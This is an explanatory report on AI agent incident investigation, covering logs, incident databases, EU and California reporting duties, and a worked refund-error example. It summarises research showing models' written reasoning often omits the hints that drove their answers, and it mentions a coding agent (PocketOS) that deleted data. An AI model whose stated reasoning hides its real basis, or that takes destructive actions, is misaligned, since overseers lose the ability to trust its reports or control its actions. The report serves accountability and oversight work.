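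Full logs also create a risk because they contain customers' messages and sometimes passwords. A log should identify the token and what it could reach, without storing the secret. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and give to investigators on request, which avoids publishing sensitive material. No single company in the refund example holds all six kinds of record, so the shop needs contracts that require its suppliers to keep the records they hold. It should also ask for notice before the developer retires or replaces the model, since nobody can replay a run on a model that is no longer available.

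### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, whereas the PocketOS agent wrote its "confession" after the deletion. Reasoning written beforehand can affect the action, but it may still leave out the deciding factor.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In one test, the right answer in every preceding example was "A". In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models often followed the cue, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points when the user suggested an answer. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned the cue and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

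Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They added hints about the answer to the questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

These questions were easy enough for a model to use a hint without writing about it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. An agent's log of a long debugging session may therefore contain evidence of how it reached a decision. An agent can copy a refund amount without writing out any steps, so a missing explanation there means very little.

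An investigator should treat the model's reasoning as a source of hypotheses and test them by replay. If an agent wrote that it acted because a class might fill up, the investigator can rerun the task with plenty of places left and see whether the behaviour changes. Customers may see less of the reasoning than the developer does, because some developers provide only a summary.

### Incident databases and reporting duties

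Other companies can learn from an incident only if somebody reports it. Public databases accept almost any incident but rely mostly on news stories. Legal reporting duties can require companies to disclose inside information, though they cover few incidents.

| Scheme | Who reports | What qualifies | Main contents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors reviewing | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Alleged developer, deployer and victims, with links to reports | 2020, voluntary |
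| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that gathers news stories | Actual or potential harm from AI | Summary, type of harm and sector | 2023, no duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | Notice to national authorities, normally within 15 days, then an investigation | With the high-risk rules |
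| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model developer | Serious incidents | Notice to the EU's AI Office, with possible corrective measures | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, or some deception of the developer | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, and whether it involved internal use | 1 January 2026 |

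The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duty to report incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it starts when those rules do.

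The European duties come closest to real incident analysis. A provider of a high-risk system must investigate an incident and, until it has informed the authorities, may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. For the largest general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice calls for developers to provide the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs.

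Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report needs only a short, plain description of the incident, so it doesn't have to identify which safeguard was missing.

The legal duties probably would not have covered PocketOS's loss, because a coding agent is not ordinarily a high-risk system under the AI Act and nobody died or was injured. The incident appears in the AI Incident Database, but the database's form is built around developers, deployers and victims, and has no obvious place for a tool provider such as Railway. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria, only seven of them mandatory. Any of these schemes could usefully add a line for each part of the action, stating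 who or what wrote it and how to fix it.

### A sample report on the refund

A report of this kind can fit on one page. In the refund case, suppose the shop's investigators discover that the model's input included a receipt the customer had pasted in from the payment service, which gave the sum in cents, as 4800. The order record, also in the input, gave it as 48. The refund tool took whole units of currency, but its description only called the argument "amount".

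| Part | Author | What failed | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of 4,800 | The model, during the run | It did not match the order record | Proposed argument and full input | Have code take the full price from the order; send the case to the model developer |
| Tool description | System provider | It did not state the unit | Description in force that day | State the unit and give an example |
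| Refund tool | System provider | It accepted any amount | Code version in force that day | Send refunds above 100 to an employee |
| Approval | Shop | Nobody reviewed large refunds | Shop's settings | Give the reviewer 15 minutes and display the amount owed |
| Payment service | Tool provider | Nothing; it paid the sum requested | Executed argument matches the proposed one | None |

The investigators replayed the complaint 100 times with each change. The original template led to 30 overpayments. Stating the unit reduced them to 4, and removing the receipt reduced them to 2. The model chose the wrong amount, but the ambiguous description made that much more likely. If the investigators had reported only "model error", they would have sent the problem to the model developer and left the description unchanged.

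The replays do not show whether the model copied 4,800 from the receipt in the run that lost the money, or misplaced a decimal point for some other reason. The report should state this uncertainty, but the shop can make changes without resolving it. The 100 limit comes first because it works whatever produced the figure. Taking the price from the order means the model no longer chooses the amount of a full refund, but someone or something still has to judge the amount of a partial refund, such as one for a scratched lamp.

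Before turning the agent back on, the shop reruns this complaint and several hundred that the agent had handled correctly, in case the repairs broke something that used to work.
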